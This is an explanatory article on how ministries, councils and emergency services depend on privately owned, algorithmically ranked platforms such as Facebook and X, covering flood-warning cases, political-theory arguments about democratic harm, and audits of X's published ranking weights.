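# Public institutions' dependence on privately owned, AI-curated platforms and its risks for democracy

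## How public bodies came to rely on commercial platforms

Public institutions are bodies that act for the state or are publicly governed, such as ministries, agencies, councils, regulators, parliaments and public universities. Since about 2010, many have opened accounts on commercial social media platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Twitter (now X), where they announce decisions, warn of danger and answer questions. The companies that own the platforms decide what each user sees, largely through a ranked feed, in which an algorithm selects and orders posts by predicting what that user will react to. Increasingly, the companies also offer AI assistants, which are chatbots or answer features that generate replies instead of sending users to the source. Whether democratic governments can safely rely on these services to communicate with their citizens is disputed.

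Kerrville, a city on the Guadalupe River in Texas, flooded early on 4 July 2025. State officials said the river rose 26 feet within 45 minutes. Residents could check Facebook for road closures and advice from local authorities. According to NPR's timeline of official posts, in Michigan Public's *Here's a timeline of the catastrophic Texas floods* (2025), the police department posted its first Facebook warning at 5:16 a.m., telling anyone near the river to move to higher ground. The county sheriff first posted at 5:32. At 6:22 city hall mentioned "much needed rain" and possible disruption to the holiday events. It listed road closures at 6:33, and at 7:32 it told people living along the river to leave for higher ground. By 7 July the death toll across the region was at least 67, including 59 in Kerr County.

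A ranked feed may not show those posts in order, so someone who opened Facebook at seven could have seen the post about welcome rain first, or none of the posts at all. NPR's timeline records when officials posted, not who saw the posts. A federal flash flood warning at 1:14 a.m. also set off phone alerts and weather radios, as KSAT (2025) reported. Hours then passed before the city and county pages carried urgent directions, a delay that no algorithm caused. KXAN's *Conflicting officials, social posts leave evacuation delay questions in Kerr County flooding* traced this gap. Because NPR followed mainly social media posts, its timeline may be missing an earlier local warning sent some other way.

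A smaller flood in southern Thailand gives a better idea of who hears an official warning. In October 2025 the municipality of Khuekkhak posted warnings on Facebook and on its website. For *Beyond community networks*, Tansakul (2026) surveyed more than 200 residents of seven villages, and only 16 per cent had first learned of the risk through the municipality's official channels. More than a third had noticed the rain or the rising water themselves. Nearly a quarter had first heard through Facebook posts by people they knew, some of whom may have been passing on the official warning. The percentages are rough because the survey, part of a master's dissertation, relies on people's memory of how they found out. Still, they suggest that more people first heard of the risk from acquaintances on Facebook than from all the municipality's own channels.

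### From press release to feed

Before the web, public institutions announced news by sending press releases to newspapers and broadcasters. Editors chose whether to carry them, and everyone who bought the paper or tuned in got the same version. Websites let institutions publish directly in their own words, but citizens had to know a page existed and visit it. On a platform, an institution's posts can appear among whatever else people are reading there. The platform company now decides, separately for each user, whether a post appears and how high in the feed.

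Governments communicated through private intermediaries before platforms existed, and a newspaper editor could also place a council notice where few readers would see it. But the council could buy a copy of the newspaper and check how its notice had been printed, whereas it cannot look at its residents' feeds to see where its posts appear.

Public bodies moved to commercial platforms mainly to reach the people already using them. Craig Fugate, then head of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), said that "we must adapt to the way the public communicates" rather than expect the reverse (Insurance Journal, 2011). By 2011 FEMA ran 16 Twitter accounts. Speed also mattered, since an official can post a warning within minutes, without waiting for a news bulletin. A basic account is free, but running it takes staff time, which small bodies find harder to spare. *Government Communication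 on Social Media*, an editorial for a journal issue on the subject, cites a finding by Haman and colleagues that large Czech municipalities were more likely to be on Facebook than small ones (Reveilhac and DePaula, 2025).

Officials also hoped for two-way contact. Rick Smith, a forecaster in Oklahoma, told his employer, the National Weather Service, that platforms let his office "gather storm reports from the public" as well as send warnings. Early scholars went further and expected social media to expose corruption and draw citizens into government. *Government Communication on Social Media* (Hansson and DePaula, 2025), a review of the research, concludes that this mostly did not happen and that institutions adopted the platforms chiefly to put information out. Two obstacles are the companies' profit motive and the impossibility of a press office holding a conversation with a million followers.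 The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, had already noted in its 2014 working paper *Social Media Use by Governments* that institutions were unsure how to use their accounts beyond "corporate" communication.

Public bodies joined the platforms despite this uncertainty. By November 2014, the main executive offices of 28 of the 34 OECD countries had a Twitter account and 21 had a Facebook page, according to the OECD. Official rules adapted too. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, told federal agencies to keep official communications on .gov and .mil addresses, but made an exception for outside services that agencies need to interact with the public, such as social media (OMB, 2023). Reveilhac and DePaula describe how social media went from an optional supplement to an essential channel.

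### When presence becomes dependence

An institution can be present on a platform without depending on it. Platform dependence is the condition in which an institution cannot reach a group of citizens in time without a service it does not control. "In time" carries much of the weight here. For a flash flood it means minutes, and for a consultation on a bus route it means weeks, so the same council may depend on Facebook for the flood and not for the buses. The group matters as well: a text-message list may cover homeowners and miss tourists. Four questions make the condition something one can check:

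- Is the platform the only or the first place of publication?
- Can a citizen read the post without an account?
- Who can change the post's reach, meaning the number of different people to whom the platform shows it?
- How long would a replacement take?

The US government had a policy on publication and access almost from the start. In June 2010, *Guidance for Agency Use of Third-Party Websites and Applications* (Orszag, 2010) allowed federal agencies to use platforms if people could get "comparable information and services" through an official website or other official means. It said citizens should be able to follow an agency and write to it without joining a social media site. The US health department's *Policies that Apply to Social Media* added that readers should be able to use an official website to verify everything the department posts elsewhere. The Federal Privacy Council still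 lists Orszag's memorandum among the policies for agency websites. But the memorandum is addressed to federal agencies, not to the city halls, sheriffs and state police forces that issue much of the urgent local information. "Comparable" also does not mean simultaneous, so an agency that posts on X at noon and on its website at five could argue that it has complied.

The National Weather Service has a presence on Facebook but hardly depends on it. Its Facebook policy page describes the platform as a supplemental channel, warns that the frequency of updates may vary, and tells followers not to rely on it as their primary source of hazardous-weather alerts. Those go out on weather radio and the official website. If Facebook shut down, the service would lose an audience for its explanations but could still issue its warnings. *Social Media*, another federal guidance page, is less cautious and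 calls the medium "an essential tool for communications during emergencies".

The clearest failures for people reading without an account involve AMBER Alerts, the emergency messages that US police send about missing children. In January 2025, phones across California received an alert that linked to a post on X, and people who tapped the link without being logged in were met with a sign-in screen. Open RSS's *Government updates belong in an open feed* describes the case and says that a highway patrol sergeant confirmed the problem to the press. The Missouri highway patrol had the same problem in July 2023, after Twitter changed its sign-in rules. Open RSS is a non-profit that campaigns for web feeds, so it has a reason to collect such stories, but the login requirement is well documented. The remedy was simple, and Colorado's investigation bureau had already adopted it in May 2024, when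 it moved its alert links from X to its own page.

The company that owns a platform mostly controls how many people see an institution's posts. It can reorder the feed, limit how widely an account's posts appear, or close the account. The institution can choose what to post and when, and its followers can share the post. The company also controls the verification badges that help readers tell real accounts from fake ones. In spring 2023 Twitter scrapped its old badges, and governments found the new grey ones cumbersome to get. That April a fake post in the name of Chicago's transportation department, announcing the closure of Lake Shore Drive to private cars, reached at least 158,000 people, according to GovTech's *Post-Twitter, Government Social Media Remains Up in the Air*.

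A public agency can quickly open an account on another platform, but it can't take its followers with it. GovTech found at least 250 US government agencies on Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, when Threads launched in July 2023. Yet Mike Allende of Washington State's transportation department told GovTech that leaving Twitter was "simply unfathomable" for an agency with its following, though smaller agencies might find it easier. Sarah Southerland, who ran the TikTok account of Oklahoma's wildlife department, was calmer about a ban because her team had learned to make short videos and could make them for the next platform. Both may be right about their own work, since a wildlife department can spend a year building a new audience, while a transportation department needs to tell drivers about a closed mountain pass the same day.

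### Whose account it is

Public argument about governments and platforms often fails to distinguish three kinds of account. An institutional account belongs to a ministry or council and passes to its next leaders. A personal account is in the name of a president, minister or mayor, who usually keeps it after leaving office. A campaign account exists to win votes for a candidate or party. Hansson and DePaula treat campaigning as party communication, a separate field of study. They distinguish it from government communication because governments can back their instructions with force.

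In practice, officials' institutional, party and personal communication overlap. A study by Karlsen and colleagues, in the journal issue edited by Reveilhac and DePaula, found that Norwegian cabinet ministers used Facebook both as heads of ministries and as party politicians. Spokespeople for the European Commission and the United Nations increasingly post from personal profiles, in informal and emotional language. Some of the researchers whom Hansson and DePaula cite worry that this weakens the institutions' impersonal authority.

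Some research finds that during health crises, people share messages from the personal accounts of mayors and governors more than those from institutions. A study of politicians' posts may therefore overstate how widely people would share a water department's posts. When a platform suspends a politician, citizens may lose a voice they wanted to hear, but the ministry can still reach the public through its own account. Platform dependence concerns institutions' accounts, and it involves office-holders' accounts only where officials use them to publish government information.

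### How widespread the practice is

*Local E-Government Development* (United Nations, 2024) examines the official portal, where one exists, of the most populous city in each of 193 countries. In 2024, 69 per cent of these cities had a portal with social networking features, up from 65 per cent in 2022. Forty-two cities had no portal to assess, so the share among the other 151 was roughly 88 per cent. Only 19 per cent of all 193 cities offered live communication with officials. The UN published a new edition in November 2026, but Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026) gives only its overall results for online services, with no figure for social media.

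By late May 2026, *Social Media Scanning* (2026), an automated civic-technology project, had checked 45,758 working government web pages in 31 European countries for links to platforms. About 38 per cent linked to Facebook, Twitter/X or LinkedIn. Facebook was by far the most common, at 34 per cent. Another 61 per cent linked to none of the networks the project checks for. The share linking to the big commercial platforms ranged from 24 per cent in Lithuania to 61 per cent in Latvia. Only 224 pages linked solely to Bluesky or Mastodon, which use open protocols, public technical standards that let independently run services exchange posts.

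The low European figure is consistent with the high one for cities. The scanner counts pages, so a ministry that links to Facebook only from its front page is recorded mostly as pages without social media. The scanner also ignores YouTube, Instagram and TikTok, and it had covered only about a quarter of the listed British and Polish pages. More importantly, both counts measure only whether an institution is present on a platform, not where it publishes first or how it would manage if its account disappeared.

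### What researchers have studied

Hansson and DePaula's narrative review, published in *Media and Communication* in September 2025, sorts the research by field of policy and by the part of communication it examines (senders, messages, media, audiences or effects). It summarizes the literature without calculating a pooled estimate. Researchers have focused most on health and emergencies, policing, foreign policy and the military. They have done much less work on taxation, welfare, schools, transport, energy and the environment, which cover much of what citizens ordinarily need from the state.

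Research is thinnest on the audience, and few studies examine who follows government accounts. Most work on responses counts likes, reposts, replies and clicks, so it misses people who read a flood warning and move their car without interacting with the post. Several surveys find that people who use government social media regard the government as more trustworthy, but the surveys cannot easily show whether the accounts build trust or trusting people choose to follow them. Hansson and DePaula list the effects of government chatbots as a topic for future research. They also note that platform companies have tightened researchers' access to data, which makes it harder for outsiders to examine how the companies control reach.

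The thematic issue that followed in November 2025 filled some of these gaps. In Sweden, Johansson and Johansson found that ministries used social media to complement traditional media, which looks more like maintaining a presence on platforms than depending on them. Cușnir found that two Romanian ministries had turned to entertainment on TikTok with no assurance of higher engagement. The study by Morselli and colleagues bears most directly on whether institutions should stay on platforms. They simulated South African vaccine debate using more than 480,000 tweets and found that a fall in posting by official and mainstream media accounts could explain the growing share of anti-vaccine messages. Reveilhac and DePaula read this as a warning about governmental retreat. The warning is useful, but a simulation that reproduces a pattern identifies a possible cause without ruling out others.

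The studies in this literature address narrower questions than whether dependence harms democracy, and the evidence on that question comes from scattered sources. Political theorists explain why dependence might do harm and define what would count as harm. Experiments and audits can isolate the effect of ranking by comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts newest first, but their results apply only to the users and period studied. Records of official accounts cover real institutions over several years, but they measure reactions more often than readership. Case reports show that platforms suspend or restrict accounts, but not how often.

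Tests of AI assistants measure how well they answer official questions, but the results go out of date quickly as companies replace their models. The experience of institutions that have left a platform shows what is lost by leaving, although those best able to leave tend to go first. The law determines which remedies a government may impose on a private company. Trials of email, phone alerts and open networks give the most direct evidence on whether platforms can be replaced, because they test whether a warning gets through without one.

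## Arguments from political theory: why dependence might harm democracy

Five arguments link platform dependence to harm to democracy. Most of the scholars who made them wrote about platforms' power over citizens, politicians or the press, and several of the arguments are weakest when extended to a ministry or a council.

### Arbitrary power

Suppose a platform's owner could hide a ministry's posts but never does. Republican philosophers, whose tradition dates from ancient Rome and is unrelated to the US Republican Party, hold that the ministry and its readers have still lost some freedom. They would have lost none if freedom meant only being left alone. Philip Pettit, the best known of these philosophers, holds that one party dominates another when it has "the capacity to interfere on an arbitrary basis" in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if the people affected have no control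 over it. On this account, a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master may change his mind.

In *Digital Domination*, Aytac (2022) applied the idea to social media companies. They can remove a citizen's posts or close the account, and their ranking algorithms determine who sees what the citizen posts. Twitter, for example, suspended Lawyers for Civil Rights, a Boston non-profit, after the group posted in support of Black Lives Matter. Aytac calls this power "quasi-public domination", because a private company has it over what people do as citizens.

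Pettit's work on international relations brings in public bodies. Pettit, in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, argues that no outside agency, such as another state or a multinational corporation, should dominate a people as a whole. *The Domination of States* (2016) attributes a further claim to him, that whoever dominates a state also dominates its individual citizens. Together with Aytac's account, these claims give an argument about official accounts:

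1. Anyone who can interfere in other people's choices without being under their control dominates them, even without ever interfering.
2. A platform's owner can hide or close an official account, or favour a friendly one, and neither the institution nor its citizens control the decision.
3. An institution that depends on the platform has no other way to reach some citizens in time.
4. Whoever dominates a democratic state's institutions also dominates its citizens.
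5. Therefore platform dependence puts citizens under arbitrary power, however well the owner behaves.

Helberger (2020), in *The Political Power of Platforms*, reaches a similar conclusion from media law. Her central concept is opinion power, a term Germany's Federal Constitutional Court coined for the media's ability to influence how individuals and the public form their opinions. European media law has long been meant to stop any one owner from holding too much of it. Helberger argues that platforms also have "systemic opinion power" because they can make other players in a democracy depend on them, including newspapers, parties and ultimately governments. She considers the mere possibility that a company might use this power for its own political goals a threat. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, whom Clyde (2022) quotes in *Are Social Media Platforms a Legitimate Component of Democracy?*,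 compares such power to a loaded weapon on a table. Helberger proposes dispersing this power. According to *Dealing with Opinion Power in the Platform World*, media concentration law, the usual legal tool for doing so, does not apply to platforms in its current form.

The second premise is open to doubt. A state, unlike an ordinary user, can fine a company, tax it or order it to carry warnings. Aytac answers a version of this objection by pointing out that laws on online speech use vague terms such as "hate speech", which leave companies wide discretion, and that legislators work more slowly than engineers. But a law requiring platforms to show every flood warning to everyone in the flood zone would leave much less discretion. The argument is more convincing for bodies that cannot make laws, such as a town council, which has little more control over Meta than a local business has.

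Defenders of the platforms can also reply that newspaper owners long held similar power over official news. Aytac sees two differences. First, newspaper owners' power comes mainly from unequal wealth, so a government or a group of citizens can fund a rival paper. A platform's power comes from network effects: each new user makes the service more useful to the others, which pushes the market towards a few giants. Second, newspapers do not directly control what citizens say to one another. The second difference matters little for official announcements, because an editor could refuse a press release as directly as a platform can hide a post. The first still applies, since a council can more easily buy an advertisement in another newspaper than move its residents to another social network.

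Competition may limit the owners too. According to Creative Economies' *How do platforms impact the news media?*, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen and Sarah Anne Ganter hold that a platform's power depends entirely on its ability to attract users and partners. A company that hid flood warnings would give both users and partners a reason to leave. Aytac concedes that a single platform can hardly suppress a message altogether when others exist, but adds that there are few large platforms and that each can make a message harder to spread. How much competition helps a public body depends on how many platforms reach the same people in time. If a town's pensioners use only Facebook, the council cannot reach them through TikTok instead.

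### Equal access

Citizens who don't know what their government is doing cannot judge it or object to it, so a democracy owes all of them this information on equal terms. But to read posts on many platforms, a citizen has to open an account, accept a company's contract and let the company record what they read. A government that publishes only on such platforms makes citizens accept a private company's conditions to get information the government owes them.

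The campaigners at Open RSS make this case most directly. They add that a record of which official posts someone reads and lingers over gives a rough indication of that person's politics. During the floods in Valencia in October 2024, the official emergency alert named an account on X as one of two main channels for updates, so anyone unwilling to deal with X had only the other channel.

Political theorists provide the principle behind the complaint, though they were writing about other cases. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that democratic procedure must include everyone affected by a decision as an equal participant (Habermas, 2022, *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation*). Aytac adopts Pettit's requirement that citizens have unconditional access to the means of influencing and contesting government. Access through an account that a company can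 close does not meet this requirement because it is conditional.

The opposing case is that institutions must go where people are. Every channel, including newspapers and official websites, leaves somebody out. Some people follow little public news except on social media, and they would lose the most if officials left these platforms. Patberg (2025), in *What is Social Media's Place in Democracy?*, notes that where local newspapers close, people often use social media to connect directly with their children's schools and with community organisations.

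Survey figures that Habermas reports offer some support to both sides. In late 2019 just under half of people in the European Union used social media daily, up from 18 per cent in 2010. But 77 per cent named television as a main source of national political news, and only 20 per cent named social media. A government would have missed many people by posting only on platforms, and a fast-growing audience by ignoring platforms altogether. The figures are now seven years old, and the social media audience has probably grown since.

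The argument gives an institution a reason to publish the same information openly at the same time as it posts on the platform, which takes little extra work for a written notice. It does not give the institution a reason to close its account.

### Conflict of interest

Regulators sometimes come to serve the businesses they are supposed to oversee, which economists call regulatory capture. This usually happens through money, including the prospect of a job in the industry, and shared ways of thinking. *Could Digital Platforms Capture The Media Through Infrastructure?* suggests that dependence can also lead to capture, because an organisation may hesitate to scrutinise a company whose services it needs. The paper is about newspapers that report on Google and Facebook while relying on them for readers.

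The same reasoning can be extended to governments, which regulate platforms but also need them to reach the public. Officials who fear that strict enforcement will cost them their audience may enforce the rules less strictly, even if the company never threatens them.

Helberger shows that companies have been willing to use their audiences against lawmakers. Google urged its users to oppose changes to copyright law, and Uber and Airbnb rallied their users against proposed regulation. A government with an independent channel could at least respond to such a campaign without relying on the company's platform. Helberger also describes how France worked directly with Facebook to develop part of its approach to regulating social media. This may have led officials to soften the proposals, or it may only have helped them understand how the service works.

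Governments have nonetheless passed many laws regulating platforms. Most OECD governments were on Twitter by 2014, yet in 2017 Germany introduced new procedures and significant fines to enforce platforms' duties. By 2020 the European Union had adopted three directives that extended the companies' responsibilities, and it was preparing the Digital Services Act. These laws are hard to explain if dependence kept governments from regulating platforms. Helberger criticizes the laws for a different reason, arguing that governments strengthened the companies' political power by making them responsible for policing speech. She could be right even if legislators had no conflict of interest, since they can also make that mistake in good faith.

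The separation of roles within government weakens the argument further. The person who runs a health ministry's Facebook page rarely decides whether to investigate Facebook, and a competition authority can do its work with hardly any followers. Ministers have more to lose, but often they would lose the audience for their personal or party accounts. This gives them a conflict of interest that would remain even if every ministry closed its page. The conflict also predates platforms, since ministers have long worried about offending newspaper editors.

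### The public sphere

Habermas describes the public sphere as the shared space, sustained mainly by news media, where citizens learn about public matters and form opinions that can influence the state. He argues that democratic decisions are legitimate only if everyone affected can take part and open argument comes first. In a large country, this requires media that direct citizens' attention to the same issues and check what people say about them. Platforms connect users without doing this editorial work. Habermas fears that some users then retreat into closed circles and come to see the common public sphere as one more competing camp. He concludes that maintaining a media structure that keeps the public sphere inclusive and deliberative is "a constitutional imperative".

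Habermas does not discuss the platform accounts of ministries or councils. Applying his view to them requires the added premise that a public institution weakens the common public sphere when it makes a ranked feed its main outlet. Residents of one town might then receive different selections of official news, and the state would be helping to damage a public sphere it has a duty to maintain.

It is uncertain how much damage platforms do. Habermas says that the data to test his hypothesis about users' perceptions are lacking. Aytac describes research on echo chambers as mixed and accepts that they may affect only some users. Cohen (2023), in *Infrastructuring the Digital Public Sphere*, objects instead that the ideal of a public sphere draws attention to who owns and controls platforms and away from how the whole system is configured. If she is right, a new owner who kept the same ranking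 system might change little.

Habermas wants platforms to be liable for false information much as the press is, but Patberg complains that Habermas leaves open what his imperative requires. Patberg looks for an answer in Habermas's own model of democracy. In that model, governments, parliaments and courts form the centre, which makes binding decisions, while citizens and social movements form the periphery, where they notice problems and demand action. The public sphere connects the two, but only if the media are sufficiently independent of both political institutions and economic interests, and if citizens can sustain their own forums.

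Patberg thinks this connection is failing because citizens can no longer reliably force governments to deal with major problems, such as climate change. He therefore argues that the first purpose of platform regulation should be to help citizens challenge those in power. He writes that platforms "should not be turned into instruments of political institutions". He doubts that governments would willingly build a public network on which people could effectively challenge them, and he expects user-owned networks to stay marginal while the largest platforms dominate. He prefers to regulate private platforms so that their owners cannot arbitrarily disrupt citizens' political use of them, and to improve conditions for alternatives.

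When a platform hides a ministry's posts, the ministry loses a way to address the public. On Patberg's view, it would be worse if citizens could no longer reply to the ministry where other citizens can see them. A ministry can cause that loss itself if it leaves a platform and removes the page where people were complaining. Theories of the public sphere therefore give institutions a reason to stay on platforms as well as a reason to worry about depending on them.

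They also show the main danger of the obvious alternative, a state-controlled channel, which a government may use for propaganda by praising itself and leaving out its critics. Even an honest government might not win trust this way, since 39 per cent of European respondents in the 2019 survey distrusted their public media. The danger of propaganda depends on what the channel carries. A phone alert telling people to move uphill leaves little room for it, but a state-run feed that mixes news, comment and official posts leaves plenty. That risk matters most for state-backed social networks.

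### Changed speech

A ranked feed gives more reach to posts that seem likely to draw reactions. Aytac cites research finding that appeals to group identity and negative emotion draw them most reliably. A press office that posts about new housing benefit rules can see the likes within minutes, but it seldom learns whether readers understood the rules. Over time its staff may write more of what gets reactions, which could make official information more entertaining, personal or partisan.

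Habermas describes such a change in the press, where competition with platforms strengthens a drift towards entertainment, emotion and personalities. He also describes Donald Trump seeking his followers' approval on Twitter every day. Neither example is an institutional account, and a tax office doesn't run for election. But it may still have reason to seek followers if it has to defend a communications budget, because follower counts are easy to put in an annual report.

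Entertainment and partisanship would do different kinds of harm. Jokes may crowd out dull notices that people need. Partisan posts would undermine an institution's claim to serve everyone, including opposition voters, who have to deal with the same tax office as everyone else. Partisanship is therefore the more serious concern. Evidence from newspapers and politicians is also least relevant to it, because they are allowed to take sides.

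There is a good case for some adaptation. A funny video about rip currents may reach teenagers who would never open a coastguard leaflet, and its advice can be just as accurate. Habermas himself acknowledges that the tabloid press made similar adaptations long before platforms did. Institutions can also refuse to take part, and many have impartiality rules that set limits for staff. The reward for adapting is also uncertain, as the Romanian ministries on TikTok suggest. The theorist Paolo Gerbaudo, whose work Patberg discusses, even finds democratic value in emotional reactions, which he compares to votes in a permanent referendum. Patberg responds that platforms used in this way become tools for those who govern.

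If companies changed their algorithms to favour calm and informative posts, this might remove the temptation to entertain. Aytac would still object, because the companies would have chosen the new rule as freely as the old one and could soon reverse it.

### What each argument predicts

Each argument has consequences that researchers can look for, but some are much easier to observe than others. Arbitrary power is hard to test because the theory concerns what an owner could do, so a year without interference proves little. Researchers learn more from whether an institution can appeal effectively or reach the same people another way. A conflict of interest is even harder to detect, since regulators seldom record why they did not open a case.

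| Argument | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary power | Owners hide, close or favour official accounts, and institutions cannot reverse the decision in time | Institutions have binding rights of appeal, or another channel reaches the same people as fast |
| Equal access | Important information appears first or only behind a sign-in screen, and people without accounts learn of it later | Institutions publish the same information openly at the same time, and people without accounts hear as early as users |
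| Conflict of interest | Among comparable regulators, those whose governments rely more on a platform act against it less often or more slowly | Enforcement is equally strict whatever the government's reliance |
| Public sphere | A ranked feed spreads official notices less evenly among residents of one area than a chronological feed does, or hides citizens' criticism | Official notices and citizens' replies reach people about as evenly in both feeds |
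| Changed speech | An institution's posts become more entertaining or partisan than its website, especially after a change in ranking | Posts keep the substance and impartiality of the website, or lighter posts lead more people to the full information |

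## Experiments and audits: what ranked feeds do to official posts

The arguments about the public sphere and changed speech depend partly on whether ranked feeds treat official posts differently than chronological feeds do. Researchers have studied this mostly on Twitter, now X. The company has published much of its ranking code, and its users could switch between a ranked and a chronological feed, so outsiders could compare the two. Facebook matters more to most councils, but outsiders have found its feed much harder to test without help from its owner, Meta.

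### How a feed ranks a post

When someone opens a ranked feed, the platform's software goes through roughly these steps:

1. It gathers a pool of candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
2. For each post, it predicts how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, report it and so on.
3. It multiplies each probability by a weight, a number the company sets for that reaction.
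4. It adds up the results to get the post's score.
5. It filters out duplicates, posts from blocked accounts and posts that break the platform's rules.
6. It puts the remaining posts in order, with the highest scores at the top.

Steps 2 to 4 amount to a short formula:

**score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)**

Twitter published the weights its recommendation algorithm gives to user reactions in 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists revised weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply, −74 for negative feedback, such as tapping "not interested", and −369 for a report. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* drew on an earlier version, in which a reply was worth 27 reposts rather than 13.5.

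The table applies the revised weights to two posts that might compete for a place in one resident's feed. The probabilities are invented, and the example omits other reactions Twitter predicted, such as visits to the author's profile.

| Reaction | Weight in 2023 | Flood notice: chance | Flood notice: points | Provocative post: chance | Provocative post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 2% | 0.010 | 4% | 0.020 |
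| Repost | 1 | 2% | 0.020 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.4% | 0.054 | 4% | 0.540 |
| "Not interested" | −74 | 0.05% | −0.037 | 0.3% | −0.222 |
| Report | −369 | 0.001% | −0.004 | 0.02% | −0.074 |
| **Score** | | | **0.043** | | **0.274** |

The provocative post scores about six times as high, almost entirely because people are expected to argue with it. But if the chance of "not interested" were 0.7 per cent instead of 0.3, the provocative post would score −0.02, below the flood notice.

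The notice has a different problem, because people who follow its advice without reacting to the post add nothing to its score. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* reports that the 2023 formula apparently ignored silent behaviour such as pausing over a post. The institute approved, because people also pause over trash they would never repost. But someone reading a flood warning may do nothing on the platform except pause over it.

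### What X's 2026 code changed

On 20 January 2026 X published the code of a new ranking system. PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reported that X had replaced many hand-written rules with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. The transformer derives from Grok, the AI model made by X's parent company, xAI. Like the old system, it predicts users' reactions, but it learns which features of a post and of a user's history matter.

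John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code X released "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) and said it gave only a pretence of transparency. Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, warned in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) that a model trained on reactions would learn that anger keeps people on the platform. The institute based this prediction on how the system works and had not measured the effect.

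X released much more in August, including the weights. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, finds about sixty predictions for each post. A like still added 0.5 points, but the weight for a reply had fallen to 5 and for a report to −234, while copying a post's link added 20. Reading time now counted too, at 0.004 points per second. If the model predicts that a resident will spend 25 seconds on a flood notice, the notice gains 0.1 points, as much as from a 20 per cent chance of a like. The trash that worried the Knight institute also gains points for predicted reading time.

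After adding up the points, the software adjusts the scores, and several of the adjustments seem badly suited to emergencies:

- When one account has several posts in the pool, the first keeps its full score, the second gets 62.5 per cent of its score, the third about 44 per cent and the fourth 34 per cent. A sheriff who posts four updates in a morning competes with himself, and the post that keeps its full score need not be the latest.
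- Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score. So do reposts from accounts the user does follow, which means a city does better to write its own warning than to repost the county's.
- If two users follow each other, the weight for a predicted reply rises from 5 to 20 on their original posts. Councils seldom follow their residents back, so neighbours' posts have an advantage over theirs.

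A separate set of rules determines whether a post can appear at all. JOPR counts 26 checks that the software skips when the user follows the author. A tourist who doesn't follow the county sheriff is therefore more likely to miss his warning than a resident who does.

The weights also keep changing. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, has tracked them since the summer. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, he reports that by early December the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. He also describes a label for posts that press people to share them. Such posts may earn no points for expected shares, although he could not confirm that this rule was active. If it is, a police appeal for a missing child could reach fewer people because it ends with "please share".

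Another rule, which was in the code but switched off, would cut a post's score by 70 per cent for people who don't follow the author if the post drew more than seven reposts per hundred likes or unusually many clicks on its link. X built the rule to catch what it calls "negativity", but a flood warning could easily trigger it, since people repost warnings without liking them.

Published code shows how X could treat an official post, but not how many people see it, because that depends on predictions for each user. Since the August release, users, including institutions, can check whether X has restricted their posts (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). X has also invited outsiders to improve the code, which its head of product said would be "amazing" in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026).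 A weather service could presumably propose an exception for warnings, but X would decide whether to adopt it, and republican philosophers object to this kind of discretion.

### Government accounts in February 2023

Researchers can measure the effect of ranking by comparing one person's feed with and without it at the same moment. Smitha Milli and colleagues collected these pairs of feeds from 806 US Twitter users between 11 and 27 February 2023. They reported in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 that the ranked feeds contained more emotional posts and more attacks on political opponents, and that users did not necessarily prefer these posts.

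*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin et al., 2025) used the same feeds to find out which accounts gained and lost reach. More than three-quarters of the participants leaned left, so the researchers matched each of the 188 right-leaning participants with a similar left-leaning one. For every account, they counted how many of these 376 people had at least one of its posts in each feed.

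The ranked feeds showed posts from about 11,800 accounts, roughly half as many as the chronological feeds, and concentrated attention on a few of them. Musk's account appeared to 179 participants in the ranked feeds, up from 94 in the chronological ones. The White House's account appeared to 25 fewer participants in the ranked feeds, one of the ten largest drops. It wasn't among the ten most visible accounts in the chronological feeds, where the tenth appeared to 32 participants, so it appeared to at most seven in the ranked feeds. Most of the other accounts with large drops belonged to news organisations, including the Associated Press, which fell from 52 participants to 12.

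Yet @POTUS, the US president's official account, fell only from 74 participants to 68 and was second to Musk in both feeds. Followers may react more to a president than to his press office, though two accounts are too few to establish that. The contrast does show that judging all official accounts by the most famous one would be misleading.

The researchers then took the 2,667 accounts that at least three participants followed and estimated how each trait was related to gains and losses in exposure, holding the other traits constant. Accounts with Twitter's government label lost exposure compared with unverified accounts (p = 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 25). The evidence that business accounts lost exposure was much stronger. Accounts gained exposure if more of their posts were agitating, which the researchers defined as stirring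 up controversy or conflict. Accounts that Musk had replied to or reposted gained the most.

Accounts that posted more links or more political content lost exposure. On average, 77 per cent of the government accounts' posts were political by the researchers' measure, so these accounts probably lost exposure because of their subject matter, in addition to any exposure they lost with the label.

Official posts often link to openly accessible web pages, which are meant to remedy unequal access, but a post with such a link may reach fewer people than one that keeps readers on the platform. An institution can partly avoid this loss of reach by putting the essential instruction in the post itself and using the link for details.

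The result for government accounts is fragile. It rests on 65 accounts, and a p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence when the same model contains 13 estimates. The label covered individual officials as well as government offices. To be included, an account needed at least three followers among 376 people from across the United States, which favours national accounts and leaves out nearly every town hall. The data cover 17 days in one country, under an algorithm that X has since replaced.

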